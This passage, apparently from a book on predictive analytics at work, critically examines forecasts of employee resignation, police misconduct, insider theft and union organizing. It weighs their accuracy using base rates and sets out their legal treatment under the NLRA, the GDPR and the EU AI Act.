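In 2019 IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, claimed that the company could predict with 95% accuracy which employees were likely to leave in the next six months (Arkansas Online, 2019). IBM used the tool on its own staff of 350,000 and also sold it. *IBM’s ‘predictive attrition program’ can identify employees about to quit* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Rometty credited the tool with saving $300 million. These are a company's claims about its own product, and the news reports don't include the figures needed to check them.

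Accuracy is as poor a measure here as it was for violent reoffending, because most people stay in their jobs. If 5% of staff leave within six months, a forecast that nobody will leave is 95% accurate. Rometty may have meant that 95% of the people on IBM's list went on to leave, but that would be a strange claim to make for a tool meant to keep them. Accuracy also becomes hard to measure once managers act on the list, because an employee who gets a raise and stays looks like a mistaken forecast. The reasons people leave can also change quickly, as they did in the pandemic. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Lewis, 2021) contrasts that change with the confident claims of 2019.

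Academic studies report high accuracy too, but many of them use data on invented employees. Many researchers have used a sample file of 1,470 fictional staff published by IBM (Barvey, Kapila and Pathak, *Proactive Intervention to Downtrend Employee Attrition using Artificial Intelligence Techniques*, 2018), and it recurs in the studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Models and Employee Lifecycle Management* (2022). One team reported 89% accuracy on it, but about 16% of the fictional employees leave, so forecasting that everyone stays would be about 84% accurate. A model that does well on this file may also have learned only the rules that IBM's staff used to create it. *Predicting Employee Turnover* (De Vos, Rickermann and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 methods on nine datasets, but the three from real companies are not public, so outsiders can repeat the work only on the others, which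 include IBM's file.

*Predicting voluntary employee turnover using core employee data* (van Bekhoven, 2017) is one of the clearest tests on real staff. It used one company's monthly personnel records, which covered age, sex, length of service, job and manager, but not pay or job satisfaction. Van Bekhoven trained models on one six-month period and tested them on the next, when 501 of 5,260 employees resigned. The table compares the best model, with its threshold set to identify a tenth of those who resigned, with two simple alternatives.

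| | People flagged | Flagged people who resigned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 200 | 50 (25%) | 89% |
| Picking people at random until 50 leavers are included | 526 | 50 (9.5%) | 82% |
| Forecasting that nobody will resign | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The model is clearly better than chance, since a manager could reach 50 leavers by talking to 200 people it flagged instead of 526 chosen at random. But three quarters of the people it flagged stayed, and it missed nine in ten of those who left. Its likelihood ratio is about 3, similar to that of the risk tools courts use. Averaged over all thresholds, only 17% of its flags were right, which van Bekhoven considered hardly usable in practice. More complex methods made little difference, probably because leavers and stayers looked too much alike in the records.

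Crunchr, the software company that supplied the data, now tells customers much the same thing. Its *Predicting Employee Turnover* concedes that personnel records alone can't produce reliable forecasts for individuals. It cites a review that identified 17 factors linked to resignation, of which personnel systems usually hold only two. Stronger predictors, such as low job satisfaction or an intention to quit, usually come from surveys. Crunchr recommends forecasting for groups instead, for example that 35 to 45 of a company's 250 best salespeople will leave next year. This is a better use of the data, but the range is too narrow. If each salesperson independently had a 16% chance of leaving, the number leaving would fall outside it about a third of the time.

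Larger datasets may help. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) used the career profiles of 87,070 people at 753 companies and, like van Bekhoven, tested its model on a later period. But a profile that shows a move to another company doesn't show whether the person resigned or lost their job. More facts about each person may also help. *Employee Turnover in Multinational Corporations* (Veglio, Romanello and Pedersen, 2025) used more than 200 facts about each of 2,932 telecoms staff in Norway and Denmark, mainly to identify groups with a high risk of leaving. An employer that let a recent AI model read its staff's messages might forecast better than any of these studies, but its staff would then have to assume that their messages were being read for signs of disloyalty.

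### Persuading people to stay, or passing them over

Suppose a company has van Bekhoven's list of 200 people, of whom 50 will resign. If it gives them all a pay review or a friendly conversation, 150 people get attention they didn't need, which does them no harm. If it instead withholds training and promotions, or starts recruiting replacements, those 150 people lose out even though they were not going to resign. The other 50 lose out for planning to resign, which they have every right to do.

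Passing over employees because a model predicts they will resign can also make the prediction come true. If being passed over raises the chance of resignation from 25% to 40% for the 200 people on a list, about 80 will leave instead of 50, and the model will look more accurate.

Documented cases of companies punishing employees they expect to resign are scarce. In IBM's published example, its system flagged a software engineer whose former classmates, also at IBM, had won promotions faster. IBM gave her mentoring and more demanding work, and she stayed. But Arkansas Online also reported that employees likely to leave didn't necessarily get the same response if they performed poorly or had less valuable skills. This falls short of a penalty, though it means a forecast helped decide who was offered a raise.

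The lack of cases is weak evidence that such penalties are rare. A company has no reason to publicize them, and an employee who misses a promotion is unlikely to learn that a score played a part. Companies also have a motive to impose them, because a company that pays for an expensive course gets little back if the employee leaves a month later.

### Two experiments in keeping staff

Better evidence exists about attempts to persuade people to stay, and it suggests that employers may not need individual scores. Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2020), in *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover and Performance*, ran an experiment with an Eastern European grocery chain that had 238 stores and about 7,700 workers. Cashiers earned close to the minimum wage, and 70% to 90% of them quit each year. The chief executive and the head of personnel wrote to the managers of randomly chosen stores, offering no bonus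 for success but asking them to do what they could to reduce resignations, especially by talking to their staff.

In stores that got the letter, quits fell by a fifth to a quarter compared with stores that didn't. The effect lasted nine months and then faded, and a reminder revived it only briefly. Managers who got the letter spent about 20 minutes more a day on their staff and less time with customers, which may be why sales didn't rise. The company still gained, because it spent less on hiring and training. In stores where the manager changed, the letter had no effect.

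The managers were probably still forecasting who would quit. Interviews and surveys suggested that they focused on people they thought most likely to leave, such as new cashiers and those with problems at home. The letter had said that half of those who quit did so in their first few months. Any employer can make this kind of group forecast by counting resignations, and managers could add what they knew about each person. The experiment didn't test whether a model would have chosen better whom to focus on.

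A second experiment, at a spa chain in China, came closer to testing that. Wu and Liu (2021), in *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity*, assigned 157 stores to three groups for six months. In two of the groups, managers received a weekly list of employees and had to hold a private conversation with each person on it. One group's lists named people who had reported negative feelings in frequent staff surveys and were therefore more likely to leave. The other group's lists were random, and the third group got no lists.

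| | Change in the rate of leaving | Change in store revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with randomly chosen staff | −13.9% | +6.6% |
| Conversations with unhappy staff | −7.9% (not statistically significant) | No effect |

Wu and Liu think the forecast itself was the problem. Employees want to know whether their manager cares about them or only about results, and a manager who talks only to unhappy people seems to care only about results. Ratings of managers rose most in the stores with random lists, which fits this explanation. Managers in both groups held the same number of conversations, of similar quality, so differences in effort don't explain the result. Targeted conversations did reduce resignations when they took place soon after an upsetting experience.

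The results come from an early draft, and finding a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the two methods differ. The lists also came from mood surveys, and a statistical model might have picked people better. Even so, the burden should now be on the company that sells flight-risk scores to show that they work better than talking to everyone in turn. The surveys also depended on trust, because employees who suspected that an unhappy answer would count against them would stop answering honestly.

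### The Chicago police study

Employers have a stronger justification for forecasting misconduct than resignation, because misconduct harms other people. Most of the evidence comes from police forces, which keep unusually detailed staff records. In 2015 Chicago released a video of a police officer, Jason Van Dyke, shooting a teenager, Laquan McDonald. The resulting investigation led to a court-supervised agreement requiring the police department to adopt an early intervention system, which uses data to find officers at risk of misconduct.

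Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig helped a police department build a model to forecast officer misconduct, and they studied a similar model in *Predicting Police Misconduct* (2024). Their data had 113,768 officer-years, one record for each officer in each year from 2010 to 2018. The model used the previous five years of complaints, uses of force, arrests, attendance and postings to forecast whether an officer would commit on-duty misconduct in the next two years. The researchers counted misconduct only if an investigation sustained a complaint, meaning that investigators found the event had happened and had broken department policy. By this measure, 1.9% of officers committed misconduct. The model used boosted trees, like the one in the New York bail study, and its AUC was 0.75.

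| Officers with the highest forecast risk | Number flagged each year | Had a sustained finding within two years | Share of all officers with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | About 125 | 12.3% | 7% |
| Top 2% | 253 | 10.8% | 11% |
| Top 5% | 632 | 8.4% | 22% |

Officers in the top 1% of predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to have a finding against them, but about seven in eight had none. Dismissing all 632 officers in the top 5% would have removed about 53 with a later finding and 579 without one. Nearly four fifths of the officers who went on to have findings would have kept their jobs.

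But an officer with no sustained finding may still have committed misconduct. Chicago received about 2,900 on-duty complaints a year and sustained only 3.1% of them. Many of the rest were probably false or trivial, and many were probably true but impossible to prove. If investigators caught only a third of the officers who had committed misconduct, about 37% of the top 1% would have done something wrong, not 12%. The model would then be considerably better than it looks, though most of the flagged officers would still be innocent. Under a broader definition that included off-duty conduct, 30% to 40% of flagged officers had a later incident.

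The researchers used changes in Chicago to test how much poor records matter. From 2017 the city upheld many more complaints against police officers, probably because officers now wore body cameras and the city had overhauled the agency that investigates them. The researchers trained one model on records from before the change and another on later ones, and had each flag 247 officers in 2017. About 12% of the officers flagged by the early model had a later finding against them, compared with about 23% for the later model. Only 66 officers were on both lists, so better records roughly doubled the share of correct flags and changed about three quarters of the names.

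### Counting complaints

Stoddard and colleagues also tried simply ranking officers by how many complaints they had received in the past two years. The top 5% on this ranking included 16.4% of the officers who went on to have a finding, about a quarter fewer than the full model's 22.2%. But a department can do the ranking with a spreadsheet, and the researchers estimated its cost at about $500,000, compared with up to $5 million for the model. Small departments have too few officers to train a good model, so they may do as well or better by counting complaints.

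A simple count works because weak signals can add up to a strong one. If an officer who will have a sustained finding is 1.5 times as likely as other officers to attract any given complaint, one complaint is weak evidence. Five independent complaints, however, would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times, or about 7.6, raising a risk of 1.9% to about 13%. Details of the complaints added little in Chicago, where a model with 30 basic counts identified 21% of the officers with later findings and one with 800 detailed facts identified 22%.

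This also explains why complaints that investigators didn't sustain were so useful. A model built from all complaints, and nothing else, identified 16% of the officers with later findings, but only 9% when it was restricted to sustained complaints. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Ludwig said that people in policing tend to treat one serious incident as the best warning of another, but that a pattern of smaller incidents is more informative. Police unions and departments often negotiate which events should trigger a warning, and Ludwig thinks this identifies the wrong officers. He is probably right, but the negotiations give officers a say in the rules, and unions and departments could negotiate over a better model too.

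Using unproven complaints is unfair to an officer whose accusers were lying, just as using arrests without convictions is unfair to a defendant. This unfairness seems tolerable if the complaints lead to a conversation with a supervisor, but much less so if they lead to dismissal. Many police union contracts require departments to restrict or destroy records of unproven complaints.

Officers in busy districts attract more complaints, so a model might flag officers just for working hard. The researchers adjusted each score for the officer's posting and number of arrests, and 72% of the officers in the top 5% remained there. The adjustment made the forecasts worse. The on-duty model flagged officers of different races at similar rates. A second model, for off-duty conduct such as domestic violence, flagged 3.6% of Black officers and 1.4% of white officers. About a quarter of the flagged officers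 in each group had a later complaint, so the flags were about equally reliable for both. As with COMPAS, that doesn't show whether the underlying records were fair.

The UChicago Crime Lab (2024), where the researchers work, presents the score as a way to direct supervision, training and mental health support. The study's estimates of savings assume that training would reduce misconduct by 20%, roughly the reduction in use of force that one trial of police training found. On that assumption, training the top-ranked 1% of officers would prevent one sustained finding for about every 40 officers trained, compared with one for every 260 officers chosen at random. But nobody in the study trained officers from the list, and, as in the spa experiment, people may react badly to being singled out.

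### Insider-risk software

Companies look for misconduct with insider-risk software, which monitors staff for signs of data theft, fraud or sabotage. The documentation for one such product, Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management, describes ready-made policies that an employer can switch on. One policy flags people who resign and then download or copy unusual numbers of files. Others monitor someone more closely after an event such as a poor performance review or a demotion.

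Software that flags an employee for copying thousands of files after resigning is responding to something the employee did. It may be wrong about what the copying means, but an investigator can ask the employee about it and check the answer. Watching someone because of a bad review amounts to a forecast, since the person has done nothing yet beyond performing poorly in a manager's view. Vendors tend to combine both kinds of signal in one risk score, so an employer that acts on the score may not know which kind it is relying on.

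Independent tests of these products on real staff are hard to find. Researchers often use a dataset from Carnegie Mellon University in which invented employees steal invented files, so the results have the same weakness as those from IBM's fictional staff. Theft is also rare, which makes it much harder to forecast than resignation. Suppose one employee in 1,000 steals confidential data in a year, and a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 7, the same as a place in Chicago's top 1%. By the base-rate formula, only 0.7% of flags would be correct, so the company would flag more than 140 honest people for each thief it flagged.

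Closer monitoring can create a feedback loop like those in policing. If a company checks flagged employees ten times as often as everyone else, it will catch them breaking minor rules, such as emailing a document home, about ten times as often, even if they behave the same as their colleagues.

### Armed officials and ordinary staff

Forecasting misconduct by police officers is easier to defend than forecasting it by office workers, mainly because of whom the errors hurt. If a police department fails to act on a warning, the person harmed may be a member of the public who had no choice about dealing with that officer. If a company fails to act on one, the loss usually falls on the company, which can also limit access to its files and buy insurance. Officers also carry weapons on the state's behalf. Nobody has a right to that power, so a department can take an officer off patrol for a while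 without taking away anything the officer was owed, whereas a worker who loses a job because of a forecast loses a livelihood.

Forecasts about police also rest on better evidence. Complaints from the public describe how an officer did the job, while insider-risk software may draw on private messages and a manager's opinion. Many officers can challenge a score through unions and formal hearings, which many office workers lack.

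The argument supports extra supervision and training, and perhaps a temporary move to other duties when the risk is high and the harm would be grave, but it does not justify dismissing officers because of a forecast. At Chicago's level of accuracy, a department that dismissed the 1% of officers with the highest forecast risk would dismiss about eight officers for each one with a later finding. Officers also have as much claim as defendants to be judged on what they have done.

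The same reasoning applies to some civilian jobs. A hospital might reasonably check more often on a nurse whose records show a pattern of missing opioids, because patients could be harmed and the pattern concerns the drugs themselves. It would have a much weaker case for watching a nurse whose file merely resembled those of nurses who had stolen drugs elsewhere.

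## Employers' forecasts of union organizing

An employer that forecasts theft or violence is trying to prevent a wrong, but organizing a union is a legal right. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union, and forbids employers to interfere. Some employers try to forecast who will use that right, or where. Employees also have a right to resign, but those who resign soon leave the employer's control, whereas those who have just started to organize still depend on the employer for shifts, pay and a job.

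This changes the value of an accurate forecast. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 warehouse workers would help start a union, and the company transfers everyone it flags as a likely organizer to other sites.

| | Weak score | Strong score |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged and transferred | 100 | 30 |
| Would have helped to organize | 9 | 24 |
| Would not have | 91 | 6 |
| Organizers left in place | 21 | 6 |

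If a court replaced a weak forecast of violence with a strong one, it would jail fewer harmless people and more dangerous ones, and most people would call both changes improvements. Here, a company using the strong score makes 85 fewer pointless transfers, but it also removes 24 of the 30 organizers instead of nine, and the union drive probably never starts. Requiring the company to prove that its forecasts are accurate would not protect the organizers, because the tools that met this requirement would harm them most.

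### Finding and fixing grievances

Employers and their advisers describe a kinder use than transferring people. LRI Online's *Unions Are Building Workforce Intelligence. Are Employers Ready?* (2026), from a consultancy that advises employers on unions, gives the purpose as "Not to surveil workers" but to understand their needs and resolve their concerns early. In HR Brew's *How companies use predictive analytics to get ahead of union drives*, the consultant Matt Antonek describes combining figures on store performance, turnover and managers' length of service to see whether a store is "healthy or unhealthy". If many workers who seem open to a union dislike their benefits, the company might improve the benefits.

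Workers can gain when an employer fixes problems before anyone complains, and doing so is part of an employer's job. But a company doesn't need a forecast of organizing to find grievances, because it can ask people what is wrong. The forecast adds information about which unhappy workers might organize. Suppose staff at two stores are equally dissatisfied with their pay, but only one store is close to a union office. A company that wanted only to fix grievances would treat the stores alike, while one that used the forecast would go to the store near the union office first.

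Real systems for forecasting union organizing use several measures that don't reflect how well a manager treats people. In OneZero's *Companies Are Using Employee Survey Data to Predict — and Squash — Union Organizing*, Brett Wells, an executive at the survey company Perceptyx, says that workers at very large companies are more likely to unionize, and that workers are more open to unions in states without right-to-work laws, which forbid contracts that make union fees compulsory.

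Fixing grievances may also not give workers what they want from a union. Kate Bronfenbrenner, who directs labor education research at Cornell University, told HR Brew that workers organize mainly for respect and an independent voice, which an employer can't give them. Joseph Brock, a former union president who now advises employers, argues that the threat of a union is good for a company because it forces improvements. If he is right, a system that reliably removed the threat could also remove the pressure to improve.

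Employers can also use the forecasts to campaign against unions, which has little to do with grievances. HR Brew describes consultants traveling to high-risk sites to warn employees about unions and train supervisors in what to tell them. American employers may legally argue against a union, and a forecast lets them start before workers have organized anyone to make the case for one.

### Scores for stores and scores for people

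The best-known system scored stores by their risk of unionizing. In 2020 *Business Insider* reported that Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, tracked this risk on a heat map based on more than two dozen measures. Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, in a July 2026 white paper for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Institute for Workers' Rights, list some of them: employee "loyalty", turnover, racial diversity, calls to a human resources tip line, workplace safety violations and distance to a union office. Amazon had a similar map that used survey answers and the time since the last pay raise, according to OneZero. *Testimony of Sara Steffens*, a labor advocate's testimony to Congress, describes another Amazon system that combined data on union chapters and the flow of union grant money.

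A store's score can lead to control decisions about everyone who works there, even though it isn't a forecast about a named person. Counting racial diversity as a risk means a store could get extra attention because of its employees' race.

Survey platforms come closer to scoring individuals. OneZero reported in 2020 that Perceptyx offered a "union vulnerability index" built from 12 million earlier survey responses. The questions asked whether managers were respectful or pay was fair, without mentioning unions. The software estimated what share of a group was favorable, neutral or unfavorable to a union. Clients could define the group by age, location, manager or a combination of such facts. Another platform, WorkTango, let clients ask workers how they felt about unions.

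Accounts differ on whether Perceptyx scored individuals. OneZero describes percentages for groups, while HR Brew reported in 2021 that vendors like Perceptyx created a vulnerability score for each employee. Both could be right, because the software may have classified each person before calculating the group's percentage. The distinction also matters less for small groups. Unless the vendor blocks reports on groups that small, a manager could see that 20% of a five-person shift is at risk, which means one person.

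Tools that read employees' messages raise the same problem. Frerick and colleagues report that Walmart, Delta, Chevron and T-Mobile use AI to gauge mood from these messages. The results are anonymous, but a companion tool can identify the employees behind them.

The clearest case of scoring individuals involves IRI Consultants. Citing a 2021 report in *Vice*, Frerick and colleagues say the firm compiled files on hospital employees that covered their personality, ethnicity, family, finances, health, disciplinary record and union activity, and scored how likely each was to organize or vote for a union. They don't say in their white paper whether a formula or a consultant's judgment produced the scores, so this may not have been a statistical forecast. That would make little difference to the employees, because either way their files would show who could least afford to lose a shift.

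### What the evidence covers

No known public study measures how well any of these scores predict organizing. Aaron Crews, then head of data analytics at Littler Mendelson, a large law firm that represents employers, told OneZero that accurate forecasts were probably possible but that he doubted there was enough good data. His firm was considering building such a tool, so he had little reason to play down the tool's prospects.

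A survey-based score also estimates attitudes rather than conduct, and many people who would like a union never do anything about it. Organizing is also rare at any one workplace. Suppose a chain has 500 stores, five of which will start a union drive this year, and its heat map flags 50 stores, including four of the five. Only 8% of the flagged stores will start a drive. The chain may still find the map useful, since friendly visits to the other 46 cost little. As with forecasts of resignation, acting on the map makes its accuracy hard to measure.

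Researchers know more about employers' general use of technology against unions than about their forecasts of organizing. Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, gathered 142 documents on union campaigns at Amazon (58), Starbucks (54) and Boston University (30). They sorted employers' methods into the four tactics of the title: watching workers, keeping them apart, flooding them with anti-union messages, and using technology to replace union labor. Surveillance was the most common, with 33 instances across the three employers.

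The study shows how the tactics work but not how common they are, and few of the methods it describes are forecasts. Reiber and colleagues chose the three cases partly because earlier reporting had already found that technology played a large role. They searched for terms such as "union busting" and did not look for employers' statements, so the documents they collected lean toward the workers' accounts. The first author helped organize the union at Boston University and wrote or was quoted in some of the documents. The researchers disclose all this. They also dropped a fifth tactic, stalling, because it appeared clearly only at Amazon, which suggests they were willing to discard a category that didn't fit.

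Frerick and colleagues cite surveys of union organizers in which employers' use of electronic surveillance rose from 14% of union elections in 1999 to 32% in 2021. The white paper also gives these figures for surveillance in general, with a rate of 36% where the employer campaigned against the union. Because organizers could report only what they noticed or suspected, the figures may miss covert monitoring and include mistaken suspicions. Cameras, key cards and work phones also became more common everywhere in that period. IAM District 70's *Workers Need Stronger Labor Laws Now More Than Ever*, a union's summary of the research, defines this surveillance as monitoring through phones, computers, key cards and social media. None of these is a prediction score, so the rise to 32% isn't evidence that forecasting has spread.

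Both organizations behind the white paper campaign for workers' privacy or rights. Most of its evidence about named forecasting products comes from journalism published in 2020 and 2021, before today's AI models existed. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, wrote in *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (March 2026) that it is technically feasible for AI to search company messages for falling morale and "geographic hotspots". It also warned that such tools carry a higher legal risk than most other uses of AI in labor relations.

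### Surveillance and the impression of surveillance

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't mention surveillance, but it bans employers from interfering with, restraining or coercing employees. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, has developed rules on surveillance from that ban. Watching organizers is illegal if it is out of the ordinary and would tend to discourage them. The board has ruled against managers who used binoculars, photographed workers in response to union activity or began sitting with workers on their breaks during a campaign. A manager who happens to see workers handing out leaflets has not broken the rules.

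An employer can also break the law by creating the impression of surveillance, even if nobody is watching. In one case, it didn't matter whether a manager's video camera had a tape in it, because the effect on workers was the same.

Both rules depend on something workers can see or on a change in what the employer does. Employers may generally continue monitoring that began before any organizing, provided they don't then aim it at organizers. HR Brew contrasts this with Boeing, which faced an NLRB complaint in 2018 for starting to monitor employees' hours and movements after a union drive was announced. A company that collects everything from the beginning and quietly runs its forecasts avoids both problems. The consultants think employers should forecast before there is any sign of a union.

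Employers also may not question workers about unions in a coercive way, but a general survey about managers and pay is less likely to cause legal trouble. In a case the board decided in 1990, workers' advocates challenged psychological tests that measured whether job applicants would be "loyal". The judge found no evidence that the tests revealed union sympathies. By the judge's reasoning, an accurate test would be easier to challenge than an inaccurate one, but someone would have to show how accurate it was. Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the board, told OneZero she knew of no case in which merely using such a test was illegal, and that what matters is what employers do with the results.

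### Proving retaliation

Punishing someone for organizing is illegal no matter how the employer identified them. To win, a worker must show that there was protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that hostility to it was part of the reason for the punishment. The employer can still win by showing that it would have done the same anyway.

A forecast makes each step harder, partly because the organizing may not have happened yet. The board faced that problem in *Parexel International* (2011), where it ruled that an employer broke the law by dismissing an employee to stop her from discussing pay with colleagues. But that worker could point to a conversation with a manager shortly before she lost her job. A worker singled out by a score has no such conversation to point to, and managers can truthfully say that they never saw the person organize. If the software describes its list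 as people with low engagement, a manager may not even know why a name is on it.

Monitoring systems also give employers other grounds for discipline. If most workers sometimes miss a target or log in late, the employer can enforce the rule against only one of them and have an accurate record of the violation. Workers normally have six months to file a charge with the board, so someone who learned of a score a year later would have to argue that the six months began only when they found out.

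A recent case shows how hard it is to prove motive even without a hidden score. In July 2026 the NLRB ruled on organizing at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse. According to its summary (NLRB, 2026), it found that one security guard had illegally watched an employee's union activities and another had created the impression of surveillance. But it dismissed the claim that Amazon had illegally discharged Daequan Smith, a worker at a neighboring delivery station. The union argued that a hostile manager had influenced the decision. The NLRB answered in its full decision that, even on that theory, nobody had shown that hostility to the union motivated an action that directly led to the discharge. Nothing suggests that Amazon used a forecast. If a score had influenced the decision, Smith would have had to discover it before he could argue about motive.

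### The labor board's position

In an October 2022 memo, the board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed treating monitoring and algorithmic management that interfere with organizing as illegal unless the employer could justify them. The general counsel is the agency's prosecutor, so the memo was a proposal to the board and did not change the law. Her successor's office rescinded it on February 14, 2025, according to the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos*. *Acting NLRB General Counsel Rescinds Controversial Memoranda* (MacDonald and Carter, 2025) reports that the acting general counsel's main stated reason for withdrawing this and other memos was an unsustainable backlog of cases. *The NLRB Rescinds Certain General Counsel Memoranda*, by the law firm Payne & Fears, notes that the change could make organizing riskier for employees.

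Barnes & Thornburg's *NLRB's Recent Move to Reduce Employers' Ability to Monitor Employee Productivity* reports, with approval, that a federal appeals court had rejected the board's attempt to extend the impression-of-surveillance rule to an employer's video monitoring.

The older rules on surveillance remain in force. *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026), an August memo by the current general counsel, lists 13 areas in which she has asked or intends to ask the board to reconsider its precedents. None concerns surveillance or algorithms, though she says the list isn't complete, and she tells regional offices to keep applying existing law. Republicans have held three of the board's four filled seats since August (Parsons Behle, *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents*, 2026). In September that majority reversed its first precedent, on how far the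 act protects workers' outbursts (Law360, *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). The board is therefore unlikely to adopt Abruzzo's proposal soon. But it has not approved organizing scores either, and an employer that used one to choose whom to dismiss would still be breaking the law, though someone would have to prove it.

Workers who already have a union are better protected than the workers whose organizing a company would want to forecast, who have no union to bargain for them. In 2025 an NLRB judge ruled that a construction company had to bargain with its unions before putting cameras in its vehicles (Bloomberg Law, *Company Must Bargain Over Security Cameras, NLRB Judge Says*, 2025).

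### A German comparison

European law regulates the files employers keep on workers as well as punishment for organizing. In 2020 the data protection authority in Hamburg fined the clothing chain H&M about €35 million for keeping detailed notes on the private lives of employees at a service center in Nuremberg. The notes covered illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and managers used them in decisions about the employees. The case wasn't about a union, and the notes came largely from conversations with supervisors, but they resemble the files on hospital staff in the United States. The authority didn't need to prove that H&M had punished anyone for organizing. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives special protection to data that reveal trade union membership, though it is less certain whether this covers a forecast that someone might join a union.

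### Presumptions, disclosure and bans

Frerick and colleagues want the board to revive Abruzzo's idea and combine it with a proposal by the law professor Charlotte Garden. The most intrusive monitoring, such as constant audio recording in break rooms or real-time scoring of behavior, would be illegal unless special circumstances made it necessary. Less intrusive monitoring would be legal if the employer had a legitimate reason for it and workers couldn't show that it was meant to deter organizing.

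A test of intrusiveness would help more with cameras and microphones than with forecasts. An employer can make a map based on turnover, safety violations and distance to a union office without watching anybody, so the map would probably count as unintrusive even though its only purpose is to predict union organizing. The test would work better if it also covered what the employer was trying to estimate.

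Mandatory disclosure would directly address the problem of proof. Abruzzo's memo would have required employers to tell workers what technology they used, why, and what they did with the data. Consultants hired to persuade workers must already report to the Department of Labor, including on any surveillance, but those who only advise the employer are exempt. In 2016 the department estimated that closing this gap would raise the number of consultants' reports from 387 to 4,194. Frerick and colleagues also suggest that workers sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires an employer to get a person's permission before buying certain reports about them. Because the act covers reports about individuals, it might apply to a consultant's file on a nurse but not to a score for a whole store.

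A requirement to disclose forecasts of organizing might amount to a ban on them. A company that told its staff it was estimating who would join a union would probably create an illegal impression of surveillance. Workers might also stop answering surveys honestly, and the company would lose the information about grievances that it says it wants.

A direct ban would be simpler. The Stop Spying Bosses Act, introduced in the Senate in 2026, would prohibit employers from using workers' data to monitor union activity. Frerick and colleagues want states to go further and bar employers from collecting or using data to oppose a union, even with a worker's consent. General laws on automated decisions mostly regulate how employers use such systems and contain little about organizing.

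Employers object that the same data serve ordinary purposes, such as safety, preventing theft and keeping staff. Wells called the union index a "cherry on top" for some clients, most of whom bought the software for other reasons. A ban on forecasting union organizing would still allow those other uses. But employers could easily evade it, because a survey that finds unhappy workers also finds many likely organizers, and a company could relabel its union score as a resignation or morale score.

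LRI Online raises another objection, that unions are being urged to build the same kind of tools, with software that maps workplaces, identifies activists and tracks conversations. On this argument, if unions may forecast who will join, employers should be able to as well. But the comparison overlooks the power employers have over workers. A union can ask a likely supporter to sign a card, and the person can refuse, while an employer can change the person's shifts or fire them. Leaked union files can still harm workers, which is a reason to protect the data but not to give employers the same forecasts.

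The case for a ban is strongest for products that explicitly forecast union organizing. Under such a ban, employers could still draw their own conclusions from a morale survey, but vendors could no longer sell them a union vulnerability index, and an employer that kept one would be creating evidence against itself.

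## What the law forbids and allows

Any ban on organizing scores would have to stop employers from evading it by renaming the scores. European lawmakers faced a similar drafting problem with forecasts of crime. Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, forbids forecasting that a particular person will commit a crime. The ban, which took effect on February 2, 2025, is much narrower than it first appears.

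### The European ban on forecasting crime

The ban covers AI systems that assess or predict an individual's risk of committing a criminal offense, "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. A system must meet every part of this description to be banned. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets each term. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

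Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behavior. It includes building a profile of past offenders and applying it to someone new. Almost every statistical forecast of a named person's conduct is therefore profiling, so most cases will depend on the word "solely". The other terms exclude whole classes of forecast.

Police may still use software that picks out high-crime areas for patrols, because it forecasts crime in a place, not what a particular person will do. But if a system uses the risk score of someone's neighborhood to forecast what that person will do, the European Commission treats the result as a forecast about the person. Forecasts about companies are also outside the ban, except perhaps those about sole traders.

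The ban also excludes forecasts of administrative offenses, such as minor traffic violations or irregularities in tax and public spending, because the Commission considers prosecuting them less intrusive. In one of the Commission's examples, tax officials scan every return for likely criminal offenses, using facts such as dual nationality and number of children, and the ban would normally apply. It would not apply if they used the same facts to look for irregularities that carry only an administrative penalty, though they might still break the Act's separate ban on social scoring. A government can't avoid the ban just by relabeling a crime as an administrative offense, since the courts also consider the nature of the offense and the severity of the penalty. But the Dutch welfare scandal showed that officials can do serious harm without a criminal charge.

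Most employers are outside the ban as well. It can apply to a company that does police work for the state, or to a bank legally required to screen customers for money laundering. According to the European Commission, it doesn't apply to a business protecting its own interests in the ordinary course of its work, where any forecast of crime is "purely accidental and secondary". Software that forecasts which employees will steal fits that description poorly, because its purpose is to forecast crime. Nothing in the wording of the ban limits it to the police either, so a court might disagree with the Commission here. The Act also forbids employers to use AI that infers workers' emotions, but the Commission limits this to biometric data such as faces and voices, so software that gauges mood from written messages isn't covered.

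### How one fact changes the result

The Commission's examples show where it would draw the line.

| Forecast | Based on | Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Who will commit crimes such as terrorism | Age, nationality, address, type of car, marital status | Banned |
| Which children will commit violent or property crimes | Links to relatives and friends with high risk scores | Probably banned |
| Whether two suspects are planning an armed robbery | Their online chats about buying guns, license plate records, forecasts about places | Allowed |
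| Whether an accused person will offend before trial | A tool trained on criminal history, age group, social behavior, income and employment | Allowed, to assist the judge |

The last two are allowed because the Act exempts systems that support a human assessment "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Suppose police score every adult in a city for the risk of armed robbery, using only age, address and type of car. The ban applies to that system. It doesn't apply if detectives run the same model only on people they have caught trying to buy guns online, to help assess those suspects, because the detectives have a reason to suspect each person before they see a score.

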